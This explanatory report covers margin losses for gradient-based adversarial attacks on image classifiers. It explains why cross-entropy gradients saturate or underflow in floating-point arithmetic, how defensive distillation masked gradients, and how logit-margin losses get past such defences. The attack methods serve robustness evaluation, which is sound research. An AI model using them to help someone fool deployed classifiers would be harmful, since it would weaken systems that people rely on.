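# Margin losses for adversarial attacks and how their gradients saturate

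## The attack problem and the terms used

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure how robust a model is. The strongest attacks usually follow the gradient of a loss function whose value should increase as the classifier gets closer to an error. Margin losses are a family of these functions based on how far the true class leads the highest-scoring wrong class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) presents the best-known margin loss.

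The choice of loss matters because an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the loss provides no useful direction for changing the input. These two failures look the same in a table of results.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the change, the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Evaluators therefore fix a budget, written ε, and a distance measure, usually one of the Lp norms. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

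A common setting is an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most attack code rescales this to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most eight levels, with no limit on how many values move. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation that uses the whole budget on each one has an L2 length of about 1.74. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 track for this budget at RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's L2 track for the same images has 20 models and allows a length of only 0.5.

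Budgets must be small because the definition assumes that the change leaves the true class the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the full range can turn any image into uniform grey, and no classifier can be robust to that. Real attackers need not respect an Lp budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the Lp setting highly limited for this reason, but defends it because it is well defined and because a model that fails under small Lp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

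### Logits, softmax and the running example

A classifier with K classes computes K scores, the logits z, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p that sum to one:

```
p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_K))
```

The running example is a four-class classifier that gives one input the logits (6, 4, 1, -1). The first class is the true one.

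| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true class) | 6 | 403.43 | 0.875 |
| 2 (runner-up) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.006 |
| 4 | -1 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

The classifier is correct in this example and assigns a probability of 0.875 to the true class. The runner-up is the wrong class with the highest logit, here class 2.

### Why the attacker needs a surrogate loss

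The attacker wants to raise the classification error, which is 0 when the prediction is right and 1 when it is wrong. This error is a step function of the pixels. It is flat except at the boundary between classes, where it jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. If a small change to the image moves the logits from (6, 4, 1, -1) to (5.9, 4.1, 1, -1), the attacker has made progress, but the error is still 0.

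So the attacker climbs a surrogate loss instead, a smoother function that stands in for the error. Two surrogates matter most:

```
cross-entropy = -log(p_y)
logit margin  = (largest z_i among the wrong classes) - z_y
```

Here y is the true class and the logarithm is natural. In the running example, the cross-entropy is 0.134 and the margin is 4 - 6 = -2. The small change above raises them to 0.160 and -1.8, so both surrogates reflect the progress. The margin also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the runner-up's probability to the true class's probability.

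Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy, and attackers adopted the same loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this was a mistake. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant factor), so minimising it in training limits the error. An attacker maximises it instead, but the error can stay at zero even as the bound rises.

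If the classifier is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or 0.693. If the classifier is right, the true class has a probability of at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so the cross-entropy is at most log K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Between these two bounds, cross-entropy alone does not show whether the attack has worked. With two classes the bounds are equal, so this ambiguity disappears.

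Robey and colleagues' counterexample lies inside this gap. With ten classes and 0.01 for the small constant in their formula, point A gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Point B gives the true class 0.49, one wrong class 0.51 and the rest almost zero. The classifier is right at A and wrong at B. Yet the cross-entropy is 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so an attacker who can reach both and maximises cross-entropy chooses A, which is not an adversarial example. The logit margin ranks the two points correctly, at about -0.10 for A and +0.04 for B.

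The example shows that maximising cross-entropy can fail even when the optimiser finds the maximum. It does not show that cross-entropy usually fails, because a gradient attack climbs only part of the way and may well pass through a misclassified point as it goes. Robey and colleagues prove that maximising the margin cannot fail in this way. If the largest margin within the budget is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is zero or negative, none exists. The guarantee covers the true maximum, which a gradient method may not find. Cross-entropy has a second weakness, saturation, where its gradient shrinks to zero although the loss could still rise.

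### One sign convention

Papers use different sign conventions, so copying a formula without checking its signs can easily make an attack go in the wrong direction. In this report, the attacker always maximises the loss, and a positive margin means misclassification. Croce and Hein (2020) use the same convention for the logit-margin loss, which they call the "CW loss", in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

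Carlini and Wagner themselves write a loss to be minimised. Theirs serves a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong class, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any. They take the largest logit among the other classes and subtract the logit of the target. On the page this looks almost the same as the margin above. But the subtracted logit belongs to the class that the attacker wants to promote, so the loss falls as the attack progresses, and the attack has succeeded once the value drops below zero. (Their version also has a clamp, a cut-off that makes the loss flat once the target leads by a chosen amount, kappa.)

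Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) use a third form in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They subtract the runner-up's score from the true class's score and minimise the result. However, the update printed beneath their formula adds the gradient, which would raise the loss, so an implementation needs to subtract it instead.

### Projected gradient descent

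The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of numbers, one per colour value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. To compute it the attacker needs full access to the model, and evaluators normally grant this. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then takes repeated steps along the gradient and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. The name says descent because optimisers traditionally minimise, though here the attack climbs. For an L∞ budget it fits in three lines:

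```
start:    x_0     = x + random noise within the budget
step:     u       = x_t + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_t)
project:  x_(t+1) = u, clipped to [x - ε, x + ε] and to [0, 1]
```

The second line is the sign step. It keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every colour value with a nonzero component moves by exactly α. This suits an L∞ budget because, if the loss were linear in the image, the best perturbation would push every value to the edge of its range in whichever direction raises the loss, and the sign of the gradient gives that direction. Mądry and colleagues also mention a more practical motive, that taking the sign makes the step size easier to choose. For an L2 budget, the attacker instead divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, as in the general formula of *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026).

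Because of the sign step, multiplying the loss by a positive constant does not change the update in exact arithmetic. A gradient component of 0.000001 moves its pixel as far as a component of 10, but a component of exactly zero does not move its pixel.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, so a colour value can reach the edge of the budget from its original level in four steps. They trained their model on adversarial examples from a seven-step version of the attack, a method called adversarial training, and used 20 steps for their hardest test. To check whether PGD gets stuck in poor local maxima, they restarted it from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of several test images. The final cross-entropy values clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would find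 much better maxima. This suggests that PGD maximises cross-entropy well, but by the argument of Robey and colleagues, the image with the highest cross-entropy within the budget need not be misclassified.

### Two forms of the problem

PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. Carlini and colleagues give a second definition of robustness, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. Here the attacker has no budget and looks for the smallest change that works.

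Carlini and Wagner address the second problem by minimising the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times their loss. If c is too small, the attack never moves away from the original image. When c is too large, the early steps greedily reduce the loss, and the attack settles on a larger perturbation than necessary. In their comparison of losses, they searched for a good c with 20 rounds of binary search, each using 10,000 steps of gradient descent, which takes far more computation than a 20-step PGD run.

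When an attack uses a fixed budget and sign steps, only the signs of the gradient affect it. In the smallest-perturbation form, the loss is added to a distance term, so the size of its gradient matters too. If that gradient grows a millionfold during the search, no single value of c works throughout. Results carry over only from the smallest-perturbation form to the fixed-budget form. Once the smallest successful perturbation is known for each test image, the number of images that withstand the attack at any budget is the number whose smallest perturbation exceeds that budget.

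### Attacks give an upper bound

Evaluators usually summarize a fixed-budget evaluation with robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. They report it next to clean accuracy, the same share with no attack. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists for the 8/255 budget, the most robust has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled as a standard test.

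A robust accuracy obtained this way is an upper bound on the true figure. Each adversarial example that an attack finds proves a weakness, but an input that survives may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with formal proofs, which give a lower bound on robustness and are much harder to obtain.

For the model of Mądry and colleagues, the bound falls as the attack gets stronger. The model classifies 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy drops to 56.1% under a single sign step of full size, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under 20 PGD steps.

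Sometimes the bound is too loose to be useful. Uesato and colleagues re-examined PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Their stronger attacks reduced its accuracy from 75% in the initial evaluation to below 10%. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image models under an L2 budget of 0.25. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its initially correct predictions after 10 steps of PGD but 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points over the same increase in steps. Across all 42 models, the survival rate after 10 steps was almost uncorrelated with the size of the later drop (rank correlation -0.006).

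The attack in that study was weak because it used too few steps. A weak loss also makes a model look more robust than it is, and more steps will not necessarily fix that. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but two cases, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. They attributed the failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

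## When cross-entropy stops giving a usable gradient

When a classifier gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is so close to zero that limited numerical precision can round it to exactly zero. An attack that follows the gradient can then stop moving. A small but nonzero gradient would not by itself stop an attack that uses sign steps, because a sign step ignores the gradient's size.

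### The gradient in the logits

Writing out the softmax inside the cross-entropy of the true class gives

```
cross-entropy = log(exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K)) - z_y
```

Its derivatives with respect to the logits are short:

```
true class y:    p_y - 1
wrong class i:   p_i
```

For the running example, with logits (6, 4, 1, -1), the gradient's four components are -0.125, 0.118, 0.006 and 0.001. An attacker who climbs this gradient pushes the true class's logit down and the wrong classes' logits up, mostly the runner-up's. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a pixel is the sum of these components, each multiplied by the rate at which its logit changes with that pixel. Croce and Hein write out this sum and note that when p_y is close to 1, every wrong-class probability is close to 0, so all the terms shrink.

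The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 - p_y, which is 0.125 here. Dividing the four components by this number gives -1, 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. These are the derivatives of another function, the soft margin:

```
soft margin = log(sum of exp(z_i) over the wrong classes) - z_y

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 - p_y) · gradient of soft margin
```

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) prove this identity in *MMA Training* for gradients with respect to both the image and the model's weights. They need the weight version to train networks whose decision boundary lies far from the training images. The identity also follows from writing cross-entropy as log(1 + exp(soft margin)), whose slope with respect to the soft margin is 1 - p_y.

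The soft margin is a smoothed version of the logit margin. It is never smaller, and Ding and colleagues show that it is larger by at most log(K - 1) for K classes, which is 2.20 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The difference is this large only when all the wrong classes tie. In the running example, the soft margin is -1.945 and the logit margin is -2. The logit margin's gradient is (-1, 1, 0, 0) because, among the wrong classes, it increases only the runner-up's logit. The soft margin's gradient spreads that increase across all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities.

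### Confidence alone does not stop a sign step

The factor 1 - p_y is positive and has the same value for every pixel, so sign steps and L2 steps both remove it. In exact arithmetic, PGD on cross-entropy and PGD on the soft margin would produce the same images from the same starting point, however confident the model was.

The same holds for APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD with automatic step sizes. APGD halves its step when too few of the recent steps have raised the loss or when the best value has stopped improving. Cross-entropy rises exactly when the soft margin rises, so APGD would halve its step at the same points with either loss.

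The factor still matters in the smallest-perturbation form of the problem, where the size of the gradient counts even if the arithmetic is perfect.

### Untargeted attacks saturate at the start, targeted attacks at the end

A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of its target class t, which is the same as raising log p_t. The algebra above carries over with t in place of y and the sign reversed:

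```
untargeted:  (1 - p_y) · gradient of [log(sum of exp(z_i) over i ≠ y) - z_y]
targeted:    (1 - p_t) · gradient of [z_t - log(sum of exp(z_i) over i ≠ t)]
```

On a confident model, an untargeted attack begins with p_y near 1, so its factor is smallest at the start, when the attacker most needs a direction. The factor grows as the true class loses probability. In a targeted attack, the factor shrinks as the attack progresses. If the attacker in the running example targets class 2, the factor starts at 0.882 and approaches zero only when class 2 has almost all the probability. By then a fixed-budget attack has already succeeded, so the vanishing gradient matters mainly to attackers who continue in order to make the model more confident in the wrong class, for example so that the error transfers to another model.

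Carlini and Wagner report that in their targeted, smallest-perturbation attack, the average gradient of the loss they describe as cross-entropy was about 2^-20 near the original image and about 2^-1 at the nearest adversarial example. They say this is because the gradient follows the target class's probability, which is tiny at first.

The explanation fits a loss that uses the probability directly, such as 0.5 - p_t, which they also tested. The derivative of that loss in the target's logit is -p_t(1 - p_t), which is small when p_t is near 0 or 1. The explanation does not fit log p_t, because differentiating the logarithm divides by p_t and cancels the factor that is small when p_t is near 0. An evaluator who reads that targeted cross-entropy "vanishes at the start" should therefore check which function the code differentiates.

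### What 32-bit arithmetic does to the running example

Most attack code uses single-precision (32-bit) floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits and a separate exponent. The exponent allows positive values as small as 2^-149, or about 1.4 × 10^-45. Near 1, the 24 digits limit precision, and the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994. A computer can therefore store 0.000000002 accurately, but it rounds 1 - 0.000000002 to 1.

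The table shows the running example with its logits multiplied by 1, 10 and 100, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The lead is the true class's logit minus the runner-up's, so it is the logit margin with the sign reversed.

| Scale | Lead | Exact 1 - p_y | Cross-entropy gradient in 32 bits | Soft-margin gradient in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.125 | (-0.125, 0.118, 0.006, 0.001) | (-1, 0.946, 0.047, 0.006) |
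| 10 | 20 | 2.1 × 10^-9 | (0, 2.1 × 10^-9, 1.9 × 10^-22, 4.0 × 10^-31) | (-1, 1, 9.4 × 10^-14, 1.9 × 10^-22) |
| 100 | 200 | 1.4 × 10^-87 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (-1, 1, 0, 0) |

At scale 10 the gradient is nonzero but wrong. The true class's component should be -2.1 × 10^-9, but p_y has rounded to 1, so p_y - 1 evaluates to 0. The runner-up's component remains nonzero because the floating-point exponent can represent a value that small. The attack therefore raises the runner-up's logit without accounting for changes in the true class's logit.

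Suppose that brightening some pixel raises the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the runner-up's at a rate of 1. The attacker should darken this pixel, since brightening it adds 2 per unit to the true class's lead. But when the true-class component of the gradient is gone, only the runner-up's rate determines the sign step, so the attack brightens the pixel. Other pixels may still move the right way, so the attack can make progress, but it is increasing the runner-up's logit without accounting for the change in the true class's.

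The true-class component disappears at a lead between 16.6 and 17.3, depending on how the code rounds. Strong third and fourth classes push this point a little higher. The relative rounding error grows as the lead approaches it. At a lead of 14, 1 - p_y is 8.3 × 10^-7, and a rounding error of 2^-24 is already 7% of that.

This problem comes from the subtraction p_y - 1. In exact arithmetic, this equals minus the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, and code that computes the gradient component from that sum keeps it nonzero until those probabilities underflow.

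At scale 100, the runner-up's probability is about 10^-87, far below the smallest positive 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as zero. Every component of the computed cross-entropy gradient is then zero, and PGD stays at its random starting point. Extra steps or restarts cannot help if the same thing happens at every starting point. Multiplying the loss by a large constant doesn't help either once the stored components are zero. The soft margin, computed directly from the logits, still gives the correct direction.

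Yu and Xu place underflow at leads of 16.64, 103.28 and 744.44 for half, single and double precision (16, 32 and 64 bits) in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*. Each figure is the negative logarithm of the format's smallest positive number. The other two columns below come from the same kind of calculation.

| Format | True-class component rounds to zero | Probabilities start to lose digits | Probabilities underflow |
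|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Single precision | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103.3 |
| Double precision | 36.7 | 708.4 | 744.4 |

Between the last two columns, the probabilities are still above zero but have fewer significant digits, and some hardware settings replace them with zero to save time. In single precision, complete failure therefore begins between 87 and 103. These limits apply only to the probabilities, and the chain rule multiplies those by the logits' sensitivity to each pixel, so a pixel's gradient can reach zero somewhat earlier or later.

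### Defensive distillation

A defence can enlarge the logits without anyone intending it. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed, is the classic case. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before taking exponentials. A high temperature gives flatter probabilities. Carlini and Wagner describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Train a first network with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
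2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

In step 3, the softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, so the network learns to produce much larger logits to give confident answers. In step 4 the division stops, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a network distilled at temperature 100. In most cases the wrong-class probabilities became so small that both they and the gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

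The defence looked very strong against the attacks of the time. According to Carlini and Wagner, it cut those attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. In the original temperature experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the rate fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use a loss on the logits, succeeded against defensive distillation on 100% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images they tried, under all three distance measures. They call the protection added by distillation marginal, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. With randomly chosen targets, distillation raised the average L2 distance to an adversarial example from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation with this distance (-0.05),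 whereas an older attack they reran over the same range failed more often as the temperature rose.

The new attacks differed from the old ones in more than their loss, so their success does not prove that saturation caused the earlier failures. A smaller change to one of the failed attacks gives better evidence. That attack used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to minimise cross-entropy plus a distance term. When Carlini and Wagner kept L-BFGS but replaced the cross-entropy with their logit loss, the optimiser no longer failed. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also restored the cross-entropy's gradient.

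The L-BFGS attack was targeted, so its cross-entropy should have had a usable gradient at the start. The attack's failure is consistent with code that computes the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. Once the target's probability rounds to zero, its gradient is also zero, and taking the logarithm cannot restore it. Computing log p_t directly from the logits avoids this problem.

Saturation does not explain every failed attack on distilled networks. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one full-size step along the sign of the gradient, failed at first because the gradients were almost always zero. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T should have fixed this, but the attack still failed. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain the result. Their own attacks found adversarial examples for every image, so the network was still vulnerable.

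The Jacobian-based saliency map attack also failed, even in the version that uses logits instead of softmax probabilities. It changes pixels two at a time, choosing those that raise the target's output while lowering the others. Using logits avoids underflow, so the gradient does not vanish, but the loss still has to compare the right logits, and this attack gives equal weight to changes in all of them. If a change would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, the attack rejects it, although the least likely class has no chance of winning. Carlini and Wagner argue that the large logits of a distilled network make this flaw worse.

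### The rescaling experiment

Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant can cause the same failure without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein tested the reverse, dividing the logits by a constant, on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Yu and Xu later found that this model's largest logit exceeds the others by thousands, so its cross-entropy gradient underflows to zero.

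Croce and Hein divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 and 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The divisor has to be large enough, because dividing a logit lead of 5,000 by 10 leaves 500, at which the gradient still underflows, while dividing it by 1,000 leaves 5.

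Dividing the logits also changes how the soft margin weights the wrong classes, so the experiment does not isolate rounding. In the running example, division by 10 reduces the runner-up's share of the wrong-class probability from 95% to 43%, leaving the other two classes with 32% and 26%. PGD would follow a different direction even in exact arithmetic.

Comparing losses on the unscaled model helps narrow down the cause. The figures below are for the full CIFAR-10 test set at the same budget. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the logit margin by a gap between logits.

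| Source | Attack | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | None | None | 81.30% |
| Croce and Hein | APGD | Cross-entropy | 79.67% |
| Croce and Hein | APGD | DLR, untargeted | 44.50% |
| Croce and Hein | APGD | DLR, nine targets | 41.16% |
| Yu and Xu | PGD, 100 steps | Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| Yu and Xu | PGD, 100 steps | Logit margin | 40.07% |

Automatic step sizes did not fix the cross-entropy attack, because changing the step size has no effect when the gradient gives no direction to step in. Using nine targets explains little of the gap, because untargeted DLR had already lowered accuracy to 44.50%.

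Yu and Xu's two results are the most useful to compare because they come from the same attack with only the loss changed. When leads are in the thousands, the exact gradient of cross-entropy points in almost the same direction as the gradient of the logit margin, unless the logits of the runner-up and the third class are within a few units of each other. PGD on the logit margin therefore does roughly what PGD on cross-entropy would have done with exact arithmetic, so the difference of 39 percentage points is a fair estimate of how much limited precision weakened the attack on this model.

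The failure did not mislead Atzmon and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, only about three points above the 40.22% that Croce and Hein later obtained with AutoAttack.

### Whether rounding matters at ordinary leads

The Atzmon model is an extreme case. On two other defended CIFAR-10 models, Yu and Xu measured leads of at most 10, far below the underflow threshold for single precision. One of these models was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Their PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 55.21% with cross-entropy and 53.94% with the logit margin, a gap of only 1.27 points. Yu and Xu argue that floating-point error also explains such smaller failures, through rounding instead of underflow.

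They first calculated the relative error of the gradient (the error divided by the correct value) for a two-class problem in half precision, rescaling the logits to set the lead. Beyond the underflow threshold, the error was 100%. It was smallest at a lead of about 1 and grew again as the lead approached zero. They then attacked the TRADES model with a version of PGD that rescales the logits to a fixed lead at every step. The attack was strongest where the calculated error was smallest, and they concluded that the error was causing the differences in attack strength. This led them to design the MIFPE loss, a rescaled cross-entropy.

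The correlation is real, but the rescaling changes the weights on the wrong classes here too. With a large fixed lead, nearly all the weight falls on the runner-up, while with a small one it spreads almost equally across the wrong classes. Either effect could produce a best value in between.

Yu and Xu repeated the attack on the TRADES model in half, single and double precision, which helps to separate the two explanations. Double precision has 29 more significant binary digits than single precision, so its rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller. If rounding had caused ordinary PGD to overestimate the model's robustness, the estimate should have dropped clearly in double precision, but it barely changed. The point of underflow moved, as expected, but the rest of the pattern stayed similar. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a practical cure. The simpler reading is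 that rounding was not the main problem on this model, and that their rescaling helped mostly by changing the weights.

They also plotted how the lead changed during attacks on the TRADES model. With cross-entropy it fell quickly towards zero but stayed positive, while with their own loss it went below zero. They attribute the stall to rounding errors that grow near the decision boundary. However, they chose images on which cross-entropy had failed and their loss had succeeded, so the two curves had to end on opposite sides of zero. The two-class calculation doesn't closely match this situation either, because it shrinks all the differences between logits at once, whereas an image near the boundary between two classes can still be far from the other classes.

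Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, extend the argument to targeted attacks and to the steps after an attack has succeeded. For each case they identify the coefficient that limits the accuracy of the gradient. Leaving out the scale they apply to the logits, the coefficients are:

| Attack | Before success | After success |
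|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 - p_y | Probability of the leading wrong class |
| Targeted | Highest probability minus p_t | 1 - p_t |

As a model becomes more confident in its current answer, the coefficient approaches zero in only two of the four cases: untargeted attacks before success and targeted attacks after success. The soft-margin identity gives the same pattern.

Yu and colleagues' error bound is less convincing. It divides a fixed error, 2^-23 for single precision, by the size of the gradient term, so any small gradient appears to have a large relative error. But single precision stores 2.1 × 10^-9 with as many significant digits as 0.21, and it loses digits only near underflow. The bound suits the true-class component when the code computes it as p_y - 1, because the computer then rounds a number close to 1. It is much too pessimistic for the wrong-class components. Yu and colleagues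 compare the losses experimentally only for untargeted attacks, so their targeted results remain theoretical.

Rounding affects the gradient at much smaller leads in half precision, which Croce and Hein note researchers had already proposed for adversarial training by 2020. The gradient's true-class component can round to zero at a lead of 7.6, which is within the range that Yu and Xu measured on the TRADES model, and the probabilities underflow at 16.6. Even so, PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy on that model in half precision as in the other two formats. On a model with leads of 20, however, cross-entropy would give PGD no direction to follow in half precision, while in single precision it would still give a distorted one.

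## Writing the logit-margin loss and choosing its clamp

These rounding failures all come from the softmax, so an attacker can avoid them by computing the loss from the logits. The gradient of the logit margin involves no exponentials, so it cannot underflow, and it stays at (-1, 1, 0, 0) however large the logits are. The table compares it with the exact gradient of the probability margin (the runner-up's probability minus the true class's) for the running example at the same three scales.

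| Scale | Logit margin | Gradient of logit margin | Gradient of probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2 | (-1, 1, 0, 0) | (-0.213, 0.208, 0.004, 0.001) |
| 10 | -20 | (-1, 1, 0, 0) | (-4.1 × 10^-9, 4.1 × 10^-9, ~0, ~0) |
| 100 | -200 | (-1, 1, 0, 0) | (-2.8 × 10^-87, 2.8 × 10^-87, ~0, ~0) |

The earlier pixel raises the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the runner-up's at a rate of 1. The gradient of the logit margin is therefore 1 - 3 = -2, so the attack correctly darkens the pixel. At scale 10, both rates are ten times larger and the gradient is -20. A sign step is the same for both gradients, but an attack that adds the loss to a distance term has to adjust the constant c to compensate.

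### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner settled on the logit margin after comparing seven objectives for a targeted attack. The attacker minimises each one, and each should be zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the target class t. In the notation used here, the paper prints them as follows:

```
P = (largest p_i among i ≠ t) - p_t
L = (largest z_i among i ≠ t) - z_t

f1 = 1 - (cross-entropy for class t)
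f2 = max(P, 0)
f3 = softplus(P) - log 2
f4 = max(0.5 - p_t, 0)
f5 = -log(2·p_t - 2)
f6 = max(L, 0)
f7 = softplus(L) - log 2
```

The probability margin f2 measures how far the target's probability is below the highest of the others. f3 smooths f2 by replacing max(x, 0) with softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), and subtracts log 2 so that the loss is zero when the two classes tie. The logit margin f6 and its smooth version f7 match f2 and f3 but use logits instead of probabilities. f4 measures how far the target's probability is below one half, while f1 and f5 use logarithms of probabilities.

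The test used 1,000 random instances on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner combined each objective with three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, and chose c by 20 steps of binary search. They report that the objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. They also varied the target, either drawing it at random (the average case) or attacking every wrong class and keeping the easiest or the hardest. These are their results when a change of variable keeps the pixels in range:

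| Objective | Random target: mean distance | Success | Hardest target: mean distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| f2 | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| f3 | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| f4 | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| f5 | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
| f6 | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| f7 | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The means cover successful attacks only, which flatters f2, f3 and f4. The probability margin f2 appears to find closer examples than f6, but it fails on 56% of the random targets, and the failures are probably the harder cases. When the attack clips the pixels after each step instead, f2 succeeds more often, at 74%, but its mean distance rises to 15.06, against 3.41 for f6. (Probability margins later did much better in fixed-budget attacks.)

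The distances in this table may be squared. With random targets, Carlini and Wagner's finished attack had a mean distance of 1.76 on MNIST, which is about half the 3.47 given here for f6 but close to its square root, 1.86. The attack also minimises the squared distance. If the table's distances are squared, f1's perturbations are about 12% longer than f6's, not 25%.

### Why one constant cannot suit every objective

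Carlini and Wagner explain the differences through c, which stays fixed while the attack minimises the sum of the distance and c times the objective. A small step away from the original image increases the distance by the length of the step and reduces the objective by at most that length times the size of the objective's gradient. The step therefore lowers the sum only if c is larger than 1 divided by the size of the gradient.

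The gradient is 2^-20 near the original image, so c has to exceed about a million. Once the gradient has grown to 2^-1, a c slightly above 2 would be enough, but the attack still uses the large constant, so distance has almost no effect on it. Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10^-10 to 10^10, and the average constant for f4 was 10^6.

The argument changes slightly if the attack minimises the squared distance, which has zero slope at the original image. Any positive c then moves the image, but the attack settles where twice the distance equals c times the gradient. With c = 1 and a gradient of 2^-20, that distance is about 0.0000005.

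Using logits avoids the problem because they change more evenly than probabilities. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's logit rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and steep later. The slope of the logit margin stays roughly the same along the line, so a single c can balance the margin against the distance.

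### Checking the explanation against f5

f5 does almost as well as f6 even though, like f1, it is a logarithm of the target's probability. This seems to contradict the account above, but neither f1 nor f5 can be right as printed, because neither formula could have reached the target every time. Cross-entropy for the target is -log p_t, so the printed f1 equals 1 + log p_t. That is negative when the target's probability is below 0.368, and minimising it would lower that probability further. The printed f5 takes the logarithm of 2·p_t - 2, which is never positive, so the logarithm is undefined.

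An earlier version of Carlini and Wagner's paper has the same seven objectives for an untargeted attack, and there both formulas make sense:

```
f1 = 1 + log p_y            derivative in z_y:  1 - p_y
f5 = -log(2 - 2·p_y)        derivative in z_y:  p_y
```

Minimising either f1 or f5 lowers the true class's probability. On a confident classifier, f1's derivative starts near 0 and f5's near 1. In the running example at scale 10, they are 2.1 × 10^-9 and almost exactly 1. The explanation therefore predicts that f5 will do well and f1 badly. In the earlier version's untargeted test, the mean distance was 1.11 for both f5 and f6 and 2.03 for f1.

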